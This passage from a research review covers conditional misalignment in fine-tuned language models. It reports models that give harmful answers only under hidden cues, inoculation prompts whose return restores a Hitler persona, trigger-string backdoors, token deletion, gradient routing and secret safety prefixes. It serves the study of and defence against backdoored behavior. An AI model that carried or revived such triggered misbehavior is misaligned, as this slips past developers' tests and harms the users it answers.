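A model can also learn a label that nobody intended. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI models on bad and harmless data, either mixed or one after the other. They then asked the models eight open questions with and without a cue that resembled the bad data. In the first three rows of the table, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. In the last row, the training data contained requests for insecure code for teaching purposes, and the cue presented each question as material for a class.

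| Training | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. GPT-4o fine-tuned on this data gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When Dubiński and colleagues reworded three of the questions to mention fishing, seafood or the maritime industry, between 1.4% and 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. None of the training examples had a label, so the model used the subject of the recipe as one.

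The harmless data confined the misalignment to a small set of inputs, which benefits most users, but it also meant that the standard test missed the misalignment. Developers who train with explicit labels at least know which labels to test. An accidental cue is harder to find because it could be a topic, a format or a phrase.

Inoculation can have the same result, because it ties the trait to the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses to a question in the format of the 90 examples. They then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of these gave their name as Hitler in at most 1% of responses. Restoring the training prompt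 raised the rate to close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. Some prompts with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back.

The effect varied widely between training runs and prompts. One related prompt produced the persona in 90% of responses from some models and in none from others. When training used a different inoculation prompt, only prompts that closely matched it brought the persona back. *Conditional misalignment* therefore presents these results as a range of possible outcomes. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the differences between prompts. Prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behavior produced activations closer to those of the training prompt, so similar activations apparently matter more than similar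 meaning.

Training on the model's own responses can reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the wrong answers, restoring the exact prompt produced misaligned answers 22% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 12%. In that case, prompts with a similar form but a harmless or opposite meaning had no effect. This fits the explanation based on surprise, since a model's own responses to the instruction are already likely. In a repeat with other models, training on the model's own responses helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

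Another remedy is to give the model examples of good behavior under other prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) inoculates only part of the data and mixes in examples without the bad trait. Pairing these examples with varied ordinary prompts reduced unwanted behavior more, on average, than pairing them with one neutral prompt. In a task on poetic style, using the single neutral prompt was worse than inoculating everything. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a more direct correction, which puts the inoculation prompt back and trains the model to respond as it would without that prompt. If this works, the label loses its effect, which is desirable here but would be a problem for a label that someone wants to use.

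A developer who suspects a hidden cue may be able to inoculate against it without knowing what it is. Tan and colleagues built a dataset of 6,000 insecure programs, each with a trigger string in the request, and 6,000 secure programs without one. Ordinary training produced a model that was misaligned only when the trigger was present. Training with a system prompt that said the assistant was evil only when the request contained "an unusual token" prevented most of this misalignment. Prompts that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

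### Erasing the token

Africa and Holmes ran the closest test of what Lu and colleagues proposed for Quark. Their method has three steps:

1. Add a new token to the vocabulary. With the rest of the model frozen, train only the token's embeddings on questions about 1,000 or so pairs of answers, one with the bad trait and one without, until the token works as a name for the trait.
2. Fine-tune the model on examples of the trait, with the token as the entire system prompt. Half of the training examples are clean and lack the token.
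3. Delete the token's embeddings before releasing the model.

They fine-tuned three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters on harmful advice and similar data. They also trained all four versions on clean examples. The table shows averages for advice on extreme sports and finance. The danger score, from 0 to 1, is for answers when the trait isn't requested. The last column is for requests for the trait in plain English.

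| Label during fine-tuning | Danger score without a request | Misaligned answers on request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English sentence | 0.126 | 17.9% |
| English sentence, first trained on the pairs | 0.123 | 25.7% |
| New token, not trained on the pairs | 0.152 | 2.0% |
| New token, first trained on the pairs | 0.129 | 1.8% |

The untrained token did fairly well even though Tan and colleagues' meaningless string had failed. Their string probably failed because it was on every example. Here the clean examples lack the token, so the model can learn what it means by comparing examples with and without it, as in ordinary conditional training.

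However, deleting an untrained token doesn't reliably block access to the trait. Africa and Holmes had started the token's embeddings as a copy of those for the word "thing", and on Qwen and Gemma, typing that word brought the trait back almost as strongly as the token itself. When they started from random embeddings instead, a single typed letter was enough to bring it back on Qwen. For the trained token, none of 21 kinds of typed prompt raised the danger score on sports and finance by more than 0.02 above the original model's. Quark's tokens differ from both, because fine-tuning changes their embeddings together with the rest of the network. It is therefore unknown whether ordinary text could replace a deleted Quark token, but these results are a reason to test this before relying on deletion.

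The other weights keep what they learned. When Africa and Holmes restored the trained token's embeddings, the trait returned. An automated search with access to the model's weights also found prompts that recovered much of the trait on Gemma and part of it on OLMo, though not on Qwen. Anyone with the weights could also fine-tune the model again. Deletion is therefore more useful for a hosted model than for the public release that Lu and colleagues had in mind.

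Deleting a token also can't remove a behavior that the model already had. Before fine-tuning, Qwen's replies to a plain request for a mean response had an average harassment score of 0.59. The score was 0.50 after training with the deleted token, and 0.25 after training with the English request as the label. The replies in the training data were probably milder than Qwen's own, so training with the English request made Qwen's replies to that request milder. Training with a separate token left them mostly unchanged.

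To remove the trait itself, a developer has to delete the parameters that learned it. Africa and Holmes compared their method with gradient routing, which directs the updates from flagged examples into separate parameters and deletes those parameters before release. Gradient routing leaked less of the trait in 11 of 12 main comparisons. It lost more of what the model was supposed to learn on Qwen and Gemma, but less on OLMo. For example, the sports data included historical background as a desired feature, which Gemma kept in 13% of answers with gradient routing and 89% with the deleted token.

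### Secret safety prefixes

A label that only the developer knows can also switch on good behavior. *BackdoorAlign* (Jiongxiao Wang and colleagues, 2024) is designed for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may include harmful examples. The company adds examples of safe responses, each with a secret prefix, to the customer's data. At inference, it puts the same prefix before every request. Wichers and colleagues list BackdoorAlign among methods that train a model to behave differently depending on a token or instruction.

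Keeping the prefix secret matters because a customer who knew it could include it in harmful training examples and weaken its link to safe responses. The company also has to control every request, since the prefix cannot protect a model the customer runs elsewhere. If the prefix is missing, the customer's harmful training takes effect, whereas a model used without the token from Africa and Holmes still has the safer default.
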